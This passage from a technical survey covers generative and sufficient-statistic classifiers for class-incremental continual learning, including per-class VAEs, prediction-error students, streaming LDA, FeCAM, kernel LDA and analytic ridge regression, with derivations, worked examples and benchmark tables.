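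In the sequential experiments with the shared model, Yogatama and colleagues trained the LSTM as a language model on unlabelled text before the first class arrived, and then froze it. Each new class added only its own label vector and word biases, so training on it could not change the parameters of the other classes. But the unlabelled text was the dataset's own training set with the labels removed, so it included documents from every later class. The experiment therefore shows that new classes can be added by training only these parameters when the language model has already been trained on their documents, but not that the language model itself could have been learned in sequence.

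Yogatama and colleagues also tested whether p(x) can be used to detect a new class. They trained the generative model on three of the four AG News classes and computed p(x) for all the test documents. Documents from the missing class tended to have lower values, as they did when a different class was left out. They suggested using such a drop as a signal that the model needs updating. However, they only plotted the two distributions and didn't report an AUROC or a threshold, so it is unclear how many new documents a detector would catch.

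### One variational autoencoder per class

For images, van de Ven and colleagues trained one VAE per class and estimated the likelihoods by importance sampling. Most hidden numbers z drawn from the prior produce images quite unlike x and contribute almost nothing to its likelihood, so a direct estimate would need an enormous number of draws. The encoder's distribution q_y(z|x) concentrates on values likely to have produced x, and dividing by q_y corrects for this preference:

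p(x|y) ≈ (1/S) × Σ p_y(x|z_s) p(z_s) / q_y(z_s|x), summed over s = 1, …, S

The correction works because the average of the fraction under q_y is ∫ q_y(z|x) × [p_y(x|z) p(z) / q_y(z|x)] dz. The q_y terms cancel, leaving ∫ p_y(x|z) p(z) dz, which is the likelihood. In these VAEs, p_y(x|z) is a Gaussian with variance 1 around the decoder's output, so log p_y(x|z) is minus half the squared reconstruction error, plus a constant. A class therefore scores highly if its VAE can reconstruct the image well from hidden numbers that are plausible under the prior.

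They tested the classifier on four sequences of classes. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two classes per task, the VAEs learned from raw pixels. For CIFAR-100, with ten classes per task, the VAEs modelled the outputs of convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10. CORe50 contains frames from short videos of ten kinds of object, and the learner receives each frame only once. For CORe50, the VAEs modelled the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet. Together, the VAEs had about as many parameters as the networks used for generative replay. On MNIST, for example, each encoder and decoder had two hidden layers of 85 units, and z had only five dimensions.

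The comparison included only methods that store no examples. Deep generative replay trains on generated images, while brain-inspired replay generates hidden features. In this comparison, brain-inspired replay was combined with synaptic intelligence, a regularisation method similar to EWC. AR1 also uses this kind of regularisation and corrects the output weights.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
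|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| EWC | 20.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| AR1 | 48.8% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 45.3% |
| Deep generative replay | 91.3% | 17.2% | 9.2% | – |
| Brain-inspired replay with synaptic intelligence | – | – | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| One VAE per class | 93.8% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 70.8% |
| Discriminative network trained on samples from these VAEs | 85.9% | 13.7% | 33.8% | 47.9% |
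| Joint training | 98.2% | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

The VAEs did better than every replay and regularisation method in the comparison. Streaming linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler generative classifier with one Gaussian per class, matched them on CORe50. The VAEs' accuracy was below that of joint training by between 1 point on CORe50 and 26 points on CIFAR-10. This gap comes from how well these VAEs model photographs. It isn't due to forgetting, because training the same VAEs with all classes available at once would give the same classifier.

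Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. When Zając and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with batch normalisation, a standard way to stabilise training, the VAE classifier's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 96.3%. Their CIFAR-10 rerun gave 55.9%, almost the same as before.

The comparison with generative replay might have been unfair, since replay used one large VAE trained in sequence and the generative classifier used many small ones. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore drew samples from the small VAEs and trained an ordinary discriminative network on them, with all classes mixed together. The network couldn't forget earlier classes because it learned them all at once, but it was still far less accurate than the small VAEs. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 13.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The CIFAR-10 VAEs generated poor images, and a network trained on them can learn to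 rely on flaws that real photographs don't have. The VAEs avoid this problem when used as classifiers because they only have to score real photographs. A density model can therefore be useful for classification even if it generates poor images.

Estimating the likelihoods takes a lot of computation. The results above use S = 10,000 samples for every image and class, so classifying one CIFAR-100 image requires a million passes through decoders. Fewer samples give noisier estimates, which can make the wrong class score highest. The following table shows how accuracy depends on S.

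| Samples per estimate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 69.1% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 55.4% | 49.3% | 70.3% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 55.8% | 49.5% | 70.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.8% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 70.8% |

Ten samples give most of the benefit, and cutting the number from 10,000 to 100 lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Exact likelihoods evidently matter less than a reasonable ranking of the classes.

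### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Newer generative classifiers replace the VAE with a stronger image model, such as a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network trained to recover images from noise, usually by predicting the noise that was added. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes how to turn one into a classifier. For each candidate label, the classifier adds noise to the image at several strengths, has the model predict that noise given the label, and averages the errors. It then picks the label with the lowest average error. The classifier uses this error in place of the likelihood, which a diffusion model cannot compute directly. It has to run the model many times for every class.

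An autoregressive image model converts an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them in order, as Yogatama's language model does with words. It can compute the likelihood of the whole sequence in one pass per class. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao tested generative and discriminative classifiers on the ten-class ImageNet test mentioned earlier, with five classes per task. They trained the discriminative classifier, a ResNet-50, both without any method to reduce forgetting and with CWR, which freezes the hidden layers after the first task and then trains only output weights.

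| Classifier | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no remedy | 0.0% | 82.4% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 with CWR | 83.2% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Diffusion, one model per task | 78.4% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Autoregressive, one model per task | 72.4% | 82.4% | 77.4% |

The experiment shows that the approach works with modern image models, but it is too small to rank the methods. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If the test used those, each average is based on 500 images, and the two generative classifiers differ by only seven images. Their lead over CWR is 18 to 25 images, which could also be partly chance. The experiment had only two tasks and did not include replay or joint training for comparison.

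The classes were also less isolated than in the earlier experiments, because the five classes of each task shared the parameters of one generative model. Chen, Inouye and Gao then fine-tuned the autoregressive model with a loss that raises the likelihood of an image under its correct label and lowers it under a wrong one. This adds a discriminative comparison to the training, but only between classes in the same task.

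A missing control is a separate ResNet-50 trained for each task. This would protect the old parameters just as well but would not solve task confusion, because either network may be very confident about an image from the other network's task.

Some class-incremental learning methods use generative models differently. *Breaking Forgetting* (2025) uses a conditional diffusion model to produce images from random noise in about 50 denoising steps. *Generative Multi-modal Models are Good Class-Incremental Learners* (2024) fine-tunes a model to write a label for an image, then picks the class whose name is most similar to that text. This model learns the probability of a label text given an image, so it is discriminative in the sense used here. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) continues the language-model version of generative classification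 more directly. Its generative classifier uses an LSTM to compute the prediction loss on a document under each label, then picks the label with the lowest loss.

### Replacing the likelihood with an error

Zając and colleagues asked whether the models need to represent densities at all. Their method, prediction error-based classification, uses a fixed neural network with random weights, called the "teacher". For each class, they train a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's outputs on images of that class. The student should reproduce them well on similar images and badly on others, because its training doesn't constrain its outputs there. To classify an image, the method runs the teacher and all the students on it and picks the class whose student has the smallest squared error.

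The teacher's outputs are arbitrary targets, used so that a student's error on an image indicates how close the image is to that student's training examples. Zając and colleagues connect this to Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that provide a measure of uncertainty at each point. That uncertainty is small near the training examples and does not depend on the target values. Under simplifying assumptions, choosing the class with the smallest student error approximates choosing the class whose Gaussian process has the lowest uncertainty for the image. The approximation relies on a wide teacher network, and in their experiments a wider teacher improved accuracy.

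In the main experiments, each method could use each training image only once. Classifying by prediction error was more accurate than using separate VAEs, with 92.3% against 84.0% on MNIST and 58.9% against 42.7% on CIFAR-10. When classes arrived one at a time, it was also more accurate than every replay method with 500 stored images on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 68.7%, while the best replay method reached 80.7%.

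Much of the advantage over VAEs came from faster learning. Zając and colleagues ran a second set of experiments under the conditions of the 2021 VAE study, with many more training steps on most datasets. Classifying by prediction error was more accurate than using VAEs by 0.4 points on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and both methods scored about 70.8% on CORe50.

The student networks don't estimate p(x|y), and attempts to generate digits from them gave very poor images. Yet they keep old classes exactly as well as separate VAEs do, because they also have separate parameters for each class, and they classify at least as accurately. Class-incremental learning without forgetting therefore requires a separate score for each class that measures how well an input fits and can be compared with the other classes' scores, but this score doesn't have to be a density.

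### Keeping the scores comparable

Densities from separate models are comparable only if all the models describe inputs in the same units. Suppose the model of class C in the Gaussian example measured x in units ten times as large as those of the other models. Its curve would be a tenth as wide and ten times as high. Comparing the raw densities would add log 10 to the log-odds for C and move the boundary with B from 6 to about 5.4, which would reduce accuracy on B from 95.4% to 90.0%. A similar problem can arise if a learner models the outputs of a neural network that changes between classes, because the old densities then describe features that the network no longer produces. Mao and colleagues avoid this by fixing both the network and the scaling of its outputs after the first task.

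Prediction errors from different students have no common scale. A student that trains for longer can become better at imitating the teacher on all images, including those of other classes, which can then be wrongly assigned to its class. Zając and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of training images for one CIFAR-10 class and halving it for another. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 29.0%. On the house numbers, where some digits are naturally more frequent, accuracy was 21.7%, compared with 68.7% on a balanced version of the data.

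Two remedies largely solved the problem. Giving every student the same number of training steps brought accuracy back to 55.8% on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 data and 68.7% on the house numbers. Multiplying each student's error by a factor worked about equally well, but choosing the factors requires stored images (500 in this test). On the original, balanced CIFAR-10 data, even the best factors, chosen on the test set, improved accuracy by only 2 points, so the raw errors are nearly comparable when classes are balanced.

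Mao and colleagues also compare errors. They train an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses its input, here from 576 features to 20 numbers, and then reconstructs it. The method predicts the class whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error. If one autoencoder reconstructed everything well, the method would choose its class even for inputs from other classes, and the narrow middle layer makes this less likely. Mao and colleagues also tried other models of each class on the same fixed features, including a VAE and a Gaussian that treats the features as independent. The following table gives the accuracies on GrabMyo and on WISDM, a set of movement recordings with 18 classes.

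| Model of each class | WISDM | GrabMyo |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| VAE | 69.6% | 81.9% |
| Linear compression to 20 numbers (PCA) | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| Gaussian with independent features | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The Gaussian is the only one of these models with an exact and correctly scaled density, but it was by far the least accurate. Putting scores on a common scale helps little if the models fit their classes badly. Even so, the flexible models were not always better. On a hand-gesture dataset with eight classes, linear compression scored 95.4% and the autoencoder 93.2%.

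### What separate models cost

Memory use and the time it takes to classify an input both grow with the number of classes, because each class has its own model. For small problems the memory can be modest. Each of Mao and colleagues' autoencoders takes up 0.59 MiB, and their whole system averaged 9 MiB over five datasets, compared with 526 MiB for TS-ACL, the most accurate competing method. But TS-ACL stores mostly large matrices whose size hardly depends on the number of classes. If each method kept growing at its current rate, the autoencoders would need more memory than TS-ACL beyond about 1,000 classes.

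Several proposals would reduce the time per decision. In the description on CORDIS, van de Ven plans to model features instead of pixels, share the encoder between classes, and use fewer importance samples for classes that already look unlikely. He also suggests deciding in stages. In the 2021 paper's example, the classifier would first choose between cat and dog and then choose the breed. This would avoid running every model, but the classifier could not later correct an error made at the first stage.

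Separate models also cannot share what they learn. The VAE for cats has to learn about fur, eyes and backgrounds from pictures of cats, even if a VAE for dogs has already learned much of the same. Sharing can even help with a class that has no labelled examples. Yogatama and colleagues trained a shared text classifier without any examples of one class, but gave it a label vector for that class, taken from word embeddings that place related words close together. The model could then sometimes recognise documents from the class, though at first it found only about 1% of them, with high precision. After Yogatama and colleagues added these documents to the training data, the model found 83% of the sports articles in AG News, and 96% of the articles it labelled as sports were labelled correctly. Results for other classes varied widely, and for some the model found almost nothing. Separate LSTMs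 cannot do this, because a class without examples has no model.

Isolation can also be unnecessary. *One Adapter, One Pass* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) studied discriminative classifiers built on a large pretrained network, which stays fixed while small modules called adapters learn the new tasks. Some methods give each task its own adapter. A single adapter that kept learning did better than separate ones on all three benchmarks, once the classifier's stored statistics were corrected for the changes in the features. It also used about one eleventh of the energy, because it needs one pass through the network instead of one per task. Separate adapters helped only when the tasks were clearly distinct. Adapters compute features, so the result doesn't directly apply to density models, but it shows that shared parameters need not cause much forgetting if the learner corrects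 for their changes.

A common compromise is to share the features and keep only the class models separate. How well this works depends on how much the shared features have learned. Mao and colleagues normally train their feature network on the first two classes and then freeze it, which gave 82.5% accuracy on GrabMyo. The separate autoencoders still reached 73.8% when the feature network had random, untrained weights. They reached 91.3% when it was trained on the first eight of the 16 classes, and accuracy also improved on classes it had not been trained on. When it was trained on all 16 classes, the autoencoders reached 95.2%, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary linear classifier trained together with those features. On this dataset, separate class models therefore did not prevent high accuracy, and most of the loss in the normal setting came from training the features on only two classes.

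## Gaussian classifiers on features that do not change

When the features stay fixed, the model of each class can be much simpler than an autoencoder or a VAE. The simplest generative classifier in practical use fits one Gaussian per class to frozen features, which are the outputs of a pretrained network that is no longer trained. All the Gaussians share one covariance matrix, which describes how examples scatter around their class mean. This method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which developed from Fisher's 1936 method. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, applied a streaming version (SLDA) to the features of deep networks. SLDA uses each example once to update a few averages, then discards it.

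### Updating the Gaussians

The learner keeps a count n_k and a mean μ_k for each class k. When an example with features z and label k arrives, the updates are

μ_k ← (n_k μ_k + z) / (n_k + 1), then n_k ← n_k + 1

For the shared covariance matrix Σ, the learner needs the scatter S. This is the sum of (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples so far, with each example measured from the mean of its own class. The new example changes it to

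S ← S + [n_k / (n_k + 1)] (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ

where n_k and μ_k have their values from before the update. Dividing S by the total number of examples, N, gives Σ.

Suppose each input has a single feature, and the learner has seen −1 and 1 from class A and 3 and 5 from class B. The means are 0 and 4. Each class contributes 2 to the scatter, so the variance is 4/4 = 1, as in the earlier Gaussian example. A third example of B then arrives with the value 7. The mean of B becomes (2 × 4 + 7)/3 = 5. The scatter grows by 2/3 × (7 − 4)² = 6, from 4 to 10, and the variance becomes 10/5 = 2.

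To classify an input, the learner compares log-densities. Apart from a constant, the log-density of class k at z is −½(z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k), which multiplies out to

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first term is the same for every class because all classes share Σ, so it cancels in the comparison. The rest is linear in z:

score_k = w_k·z + b_k, with w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

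If some classes are more frequent than others, Bayes' rule adds log p(k) to b_k, a term that Hayes and Kanan leave out. The classifier has the same form as the output layer of a discriminative network, but its weights come from a formula instead of gradient descent. The new example changes the log-odds of B against A from 4x − 8 to 2.5x − 6.25, so the boundary moves from x = 2 to x = 2.5. With many features, Σ may have no inverse, so Hayes and Kanan mix a small multiple of the identity matrix into Σ before inverting it.

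### Why the order makes no difference

The scatter can also be written as

S = Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ − Σ_k n_k μ_k μ_kᵀ

where i runs over all examples. In the example this is 85 − (2 × 0² + 3 × 5²) = 10, as before. Everything the classifier needs therefore follows from the count of each class, the sum of its features, and one sum of squares and products over all examples. These are its sufficient statistics. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, apart from rounding, so the examples can arrive class by class or thoroughly mixed. After the last one, the classifier is the same as if it had learned all the classes together.

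Hayes and Kanan's published update formula does not quite have this property. It weights the new deviation by t/(t + 1), where t counts the examples of all classes, instead of by n_k/(n_k + 1). In the example, this gives a variance of 2.24 instead of 2. If an example of A with the value 2 also arrives, the variance is 2.45 when that example comes before the 7 and 2.42 when it comes after. The exact value is 2.11 in both cases. Hayes and Kanan note that their covariance matrix is sensitive to the order of the classes, and expect gradual forgetting at most. The two weights are nearly equal once a class has many examples, and replacing t with n_k removes the problem.

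As a control, they trained an ordinary softmax output layer by gradient descent on frozen features. For ImageNet, they trained the hidden layers on 100 of the 1,000 classes. For CORe50, they started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned on the first 1,200 video frames. The values below are accuracies divided by those of a whole network trained jointly, averaged over the stages of learning.

| Output layer on frozen features | ImageNet, class by class | CORe50, shuffled | CORe50, class by class |
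|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, gradient descent, one pass | 0.146 | 0.975 | 0.340 |
| SLDA | 0.752 | 0.976 | 0.958 |
| Softmax, joint training | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.954 |

Freezing the features is not enough to prevent forgetting, since the softmax layer works well on shuffled data but fails when the classes come in sequence. SLDA does almost equally well in both cases. (Its two CORe50 values can differ because they average over intermediate stages with different classes, and because the fine-tuned features depend on which frames come first.) On ImageNet, SLDA scores lower than the jointly trained softmax layer. That layer scores lower than the whole network, whose hidden layers had learned from all 1,000 classes. SLDA learned ImageNet in 30 minutes, while iCaRL, a replay method that scored 0.692, took 62 hours. SLDA's covariance matrix takes up about 1 MB, compared with 3 GB for iCaRL's stored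 images.

### From class means to full covariance matrices

An even simpler classifier keeps only the class means and picks the nearest one. This nearest class mean classifier is equivalent to LDA with the identity matrix as covariance, if it uses Euclidean distance (many versions compare angles instead). It is optimal under neural collapse, when the features of each class have shrunk to a single point, which tends to happen near the end of long training. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that continual learners rarely reach this state, because they often stop training early to avoid overfitting and restrict later training to protect old classes. The features of a class then form an extended and sometimes curved cloud, which Yi and colleagues describe with several local centres as well as the mean.

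Classes that the network was not trained on are the hardest to classify. In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on half the classes of CIFAR-100, froze it and then added the other half. Euclidean distance classified the first half very well but did much worse on the second, whose features were more widely and unevenly spread. *FeCAM* instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k), which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features vary a lot. This distance can also serve as an outlier score. They tested it with one shared covariance matrix and with a separate matrix Σ_k for each class. The table shows accuracy averaged over all stages, with half the classes in the first task and the rest in five more.

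| What the learner keeps | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 64.8% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| Means and a shared covariance | 68.8% | 56.0% | 75.8% |
| Means and a covariance per class | 70.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% |
| Joint training of the whole network | 79.2% | 66.1% | 84.7% |

Part of the gain comes from taking the square root of every feature, which makes the distributions less skewed. On CIFAR-100, this step alone raises the accuracy of the classifier that uses class means from 64.8% to 66.6%.

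A separate covariance matrix for each class is hard to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but the network produces 512 features, so a class's covariance matrix has no inverse. Without correction, full matrices gave a final accuracy of 14.6%, compared with 51.6% for plain class means. Goswami and colleagues added constants to the matrices to make them invertible and rescaled each one so that every feature had variance 1. Together with the square roots, these steps raised the final accuracy to 62.1%.

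The rescaling is necessary because distances to tight and loose classes are not comparable without it. A true Gaussian log-density corrects for the spread of each class with the term −½ log det Σ_k, but FeCAM leaves this term out, so its score is only a distance. The score still works even though it is not a log-density, as do the prediction errors and reconstruction errors in the previous section.

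With a covariance matrix for each class, the boundaries become curved and storage grows with the number of classes. For 100 ImageNet classes, FeCAM needed 106 MB, less than the 312 MB needed to store 2,000 images. Its accuracy also depends on the features, and final accuracy fell from 62.1% to 48.1% when the first task contained only 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

When a single Gaussian is too crude for a class, a mixture of several can replace it. *High Semantic Features for the Continual Learning of Complex Emotions* (Geoffroy, Gerspacher and Prevost, 2025) fits such mixtures to 17 measurements of facial muscle activity, which an existing program extracts from photographs. The classifier learned seven basic expressions (including neutral), then 15 compound ones such as "happily surprised", and reached 75% accuracy on all 22. Fitting a mixture takes repeated passes over the examples of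 a class, so simple running sums are not enough. The order of the later tasks still makes no difference, because each class has its own mixture and the measurements never change.

### Kernel features and large pretrained models

Another way to get curved boundaries is to keep LDA and transform the features. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, replace the feature vector x with 5,000 new features of the form

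√(2/D) cos(ω_j·x + β_j), for j = 1, …, D

where D = 5,000. They draw the vectors ω_j and the shifts β_j at random before the first class arrives and never change them. The dot product of two transformed inputs approximates exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), a standard measure of similarity called the radial basis function kernel. Linear boundaries between the new features correspond to curved boundaries between the old ones. The method, kernel LDA (KLDA), then computes class means and a shared covariance matrix as before. It processes all the examples of a class together, so its covariance update is exact.

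Momeni and colleagues tested KLDA on four text datasets with 64 to 150 classes, using features from BART-base, a language model with about 140 million parameters. Joint training here means fine-tuning the whole language model on all classes at once.

| Method | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in sequence, no remedy | 42.1% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Nearest class mean | 83.6% | 71.1% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
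| LDA | 93.7% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| KLDA | 95.9% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| Five KLDA models, averaged | 96.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| Joint training | 95.3% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement over class means comes from the shared covariance matrix, which adds 10 to 18 points, while the kernel adds at most about 3 more. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports the same KLDA results and concludes that a learner can match joint training without modifying the pretrained model. Comparing the average of five KLDA models with a single fine-tuned model favors KLDA, but even one KLDA model beats joint training on two of the four datasets.

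On images, the results depend more on the dataset. With features from DINOv2-base, a vision model trained without labels, KLDA was within 0.1 points of joint training on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 196 car models. It was 1.5 points behind on CIFAR-100 and about 3 points behind on Tiny ImageNet.

Momeni and colleagues chose a vision model trained without labels because many others were trained on labelled images of the classes that the continual learner is supposed to meet for the first time. Goswami and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap with a network pretrained without the 389 ImageNet classes that most resemble those of CIFAR-100. Accuracy dropped somewhat for both classifiers they tested, but FeCAM stayed about 10 points ahead of the nearest-class-mean classifier.

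### Ridge regression keeps the same sums

All these classifiers describe the inputs of each class. Ridge regression provides a direct test of whether these descriptions prevent forgetting, because it is discriminative but also learns from running sums.

For each example, let h be the feature vector and y a list of targets with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Ridge regression chooses the weight matrix W that minimises

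Σ_i ‖Wᵀh_i − y_i‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, with G = Σ_i h_i h_iᵀ and C = Σ_i h_i y_iᵀ

The matrix G, called the Gram or autocorrelation matrix, is a sum over all examples. Each column of C is the sum of the feature vectors of one class. When new classes arrive, the learner adds their contributions to the two sums and solves for W again. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) states that the learner in a recent version of the method carries only sufficient statistics from one task to the next.

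This method is close to LDA, as the five numbers from the earlier example show. With a constant feature of 1 added to each number, so that the regression can have an intercept, G contains the number of examples (5), their sum (15) and their sum of squares (85). The columns of C contain the count and sum of each class, which are 2 and 0 for A and 3 and 15 for B. LDA needs the same sums, so the two methods store the same information about past examples and differ only in what they compute from it. With λ = 0, the regression gives A a score of 0.85 − 0.15x and B a score of 0.15 + 0.15x, which puts the boundary at x = 2.33. LDA puts it at 2.34 if it uses the observed class frequencies of 2/5 and 3/5.

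These sums also provide the comparison between old and new classes that ordinary sequential training lacks. The squared error over all examples equals

tr(WᵀGW) − 2 tr(WᵀC) + N

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. G and C therefore determine the exact loss on the old data for any weights. That loss includes the scores of new classes on old inputs, where the target is zero. Cross-entropy doesn't reduce to a few sums in this way, so a softmax layer needs the old examples themselves. EWC also keeps a quadratic function of the weights, but it only approximates the old loss near the old solution.

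Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *ACIL*, introduced ridge regression to class-incremental learning under the name analytic class-incremental learning. They train a network on half the classes, freeze its hidden layers and expand their outputs with a random, fixed layer. Instead of recomputing the inverse R = (G + λI)⁻¹ from scratch, they update it directly. If X contains the features of the new examples, one per row, and R already includes them, the weights of the old classes change to

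W_old ← W_old − R XᵀX W_old

The product XW_old contains the old classes' scores on the new examples. These scores should be zero, and the update corrects the weights accordingly. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the result is identical to joint ridge regression on all the data, so the learner forgets nothing even though the old weights change with every task.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy averaged over all stages was 66.3% when the second half of the classes arrived in five tasks and 66.0% when it arrived in fifty. PODNet, a replay method with 20 stored images per class, dropped from 64.8% to 58.0%. Dividing the classes into more tasks changes which stages are averaged, so Zhuang and colleagues' results would differ somewhat even with exact arithmetic, though they attribute the small differences to rounding. Accuracy on the first 50 classes still fell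 by about 9 points as the other 50 arrived, but they point out that it would also fall under joint training.

### Random projections and the comparison with joint training

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) describe their method, *RanPAC*, in terms of class prototypes, like the nearest class mean, but its formula is also ridge regression. They project the features of a pretrained vision network onto 10,000 random directions and apply a nonlinear function. *AnaCP* (2025) describes this kind of projection as acting like a kernel. The nonlinear function is needed because a linear classifier on linearly transformed features is still linear in the original ones, and McDonnell and colleagues found that the projection gave no benefit without it. In the full method, they also adapt the network to the first task with a small number of extra parameters, then freeze these along with the rest of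 the network.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.4% | 61.2% | 85.1% | 37.7% |
| Ridge regression | 87.0% | 67.6% | 86.8% | 62.2% |
| Ridge regression, random projection | 89.0% | 71.8% | 88.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, network adapted to first task | 92.2% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| Softmax output layer, joint training | 87.9% | 72.0% | 88.7% | 51.7% |
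| Whole network, joint training | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 86.9% |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, origami and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. On this dataset and on the cars, joint training of the whole network is still about 9 points better than the full method, while on the birds the two are nearly equal. The jointly trained softmax output layer is a less reliable reference. On the cars, it scored 10 points lower than ridge regression, which learned the classes in sequence from the same frozen features, so it was evidently far from the best linear classifier.

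Adapting the network improves accuracy but makes the result depend on which classes come first. McDonnell and colleagues found that without adaptation, final accuracy was the same for every random assignment of classes to tasks when all classes had the same number of examples, and nearly the same otherwise. Accuracy varied more with adaptation and tended to be higher when the first task was larger. The order can also affect accuracy through λ, because they choose a new value after each task using only that task's data.

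### What protects the old classes

On frozen features, a discriminative softmax layer trained by gradient descent forgets old classes, while LDA, which is generative, and ridge regression, which is discriminative, do not. LDA and ridge regression avoid forgetting because their sufficient statistics add up over examples and the features stay the same. If the features changed, the stored sums and Gaussians would go out of date. Since ridge regression is discriminative, this protection does not require a density model. It does not require separate parameters for each class either, since LDA shares its covariance matrix among all classes and ridge regression changes its old weights with every task.

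In ridge regression, all classes depend on the same inverse matrix, and this sharing has practical consequences. *SPARCL* (2026) describes the coupling as overlooked. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026), which deals with classes of very unequal size, links the numerical stability of this inverse to how well the classifier generalises. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the term λI, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.3% to 51.1%.

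The sums can take up more space than stored images. With 8,000 expanded features, the matrix of Zhuang and colleagues has 64 million entries, about ten times as many numbers as it takes to store 20 CIFAR-100 images per class. But 20 full-sized ImageNet photographs per class would take up nearly 50 times as much space as the matrix.

The Gaussian classifier still has some advantages unrelated to forgetting. It provides a density, which ridge regression lacks, and the user can still reset the class frequencies separately. In the five-number example, resetting the frequencies to equal moves the LDA boundary from 2.34 to 2.5. To make the same change, ridge regression would have to give the examples of A more weight in G, but G stores the squares of both classes only as a single sum.

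### A test on muscle signals

Yoneda and colleagues compared eight methods on recordings of muscle activity. Two are generative Gaussian classifiers. One is SLDA, and the other is SMCM, the group's own classifier from the earlier examples, which models each motion separately. The other six methods are discriminative. One is an incremental support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes and stores the examples closest to them, and five are deep networks with different remedies for forgetting. The table shows backward transfer on the four datasets, which contain between 6 and 16 motions.

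| Method | 6 motions | 14 motions | 10 motions | 16 motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMCM | −0.033 | −0.052 | −0.082 | −0.079 |
| SLDA | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.078 | −0.119 |
| Support vector machine | −0.322 | −0.108 | −0.409 | −0.206 |
| Replay of real examples | −0.090 | −0.049 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| Generative replay | −0.424 | −0.617 | −0.532 | −0.368 |
| A-GEM (stored examples constrain updates) | −0.414 | −0.463 | −0.536 | −0.639 |
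| CWR+ (adjusts output weights) | −0.739 | −0.462 | −0.551 | −0.300 |
| LwF | −0.796 | −0.896 | −0.937 | −0.793 |

SMCM's final accuracy was 94.8%, 89.1%, 77.3% and 68.5%, in the order of the columns. SLDA was less accurate on every dataset and reached only 53.9% on the one with 16 motions. Replay of real examples was about as accurate as SMCM but needed far more memory for its network and stored recordings. The two generative classifiers needed little memory because the signals have few dimensions. With 12 electrodes, a covariance matrix has 144 entries, so 16 such matrices contain only 2,304 numbers. Joint training was the most accurate and used the most memory.

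Yoneda and colleagues gave the generative classifiers and the deep networks different inputs, which could partly explain the differences in accuracy. SMCM, SLDA and the support vector machine received smoothed signal strengths, one per electrode. The deep networks received quarter-second windows of signal, resized to images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each group received its usual preprocessing. Most of the deep networks also kept changing their features. The support vector machine is the fairest discriminative comparison, and it lost more accuracy on old motions than SMCM and SLDA on all four datasets. However, it keeps only examples near the old boundaries, which may be the wrong ones for drawing boundaries with new motions. Ridge regression on the smoothed signals would have been a better test of whether a density model matters, but the study did not include it. All experiments used a single fixed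 order of motions.

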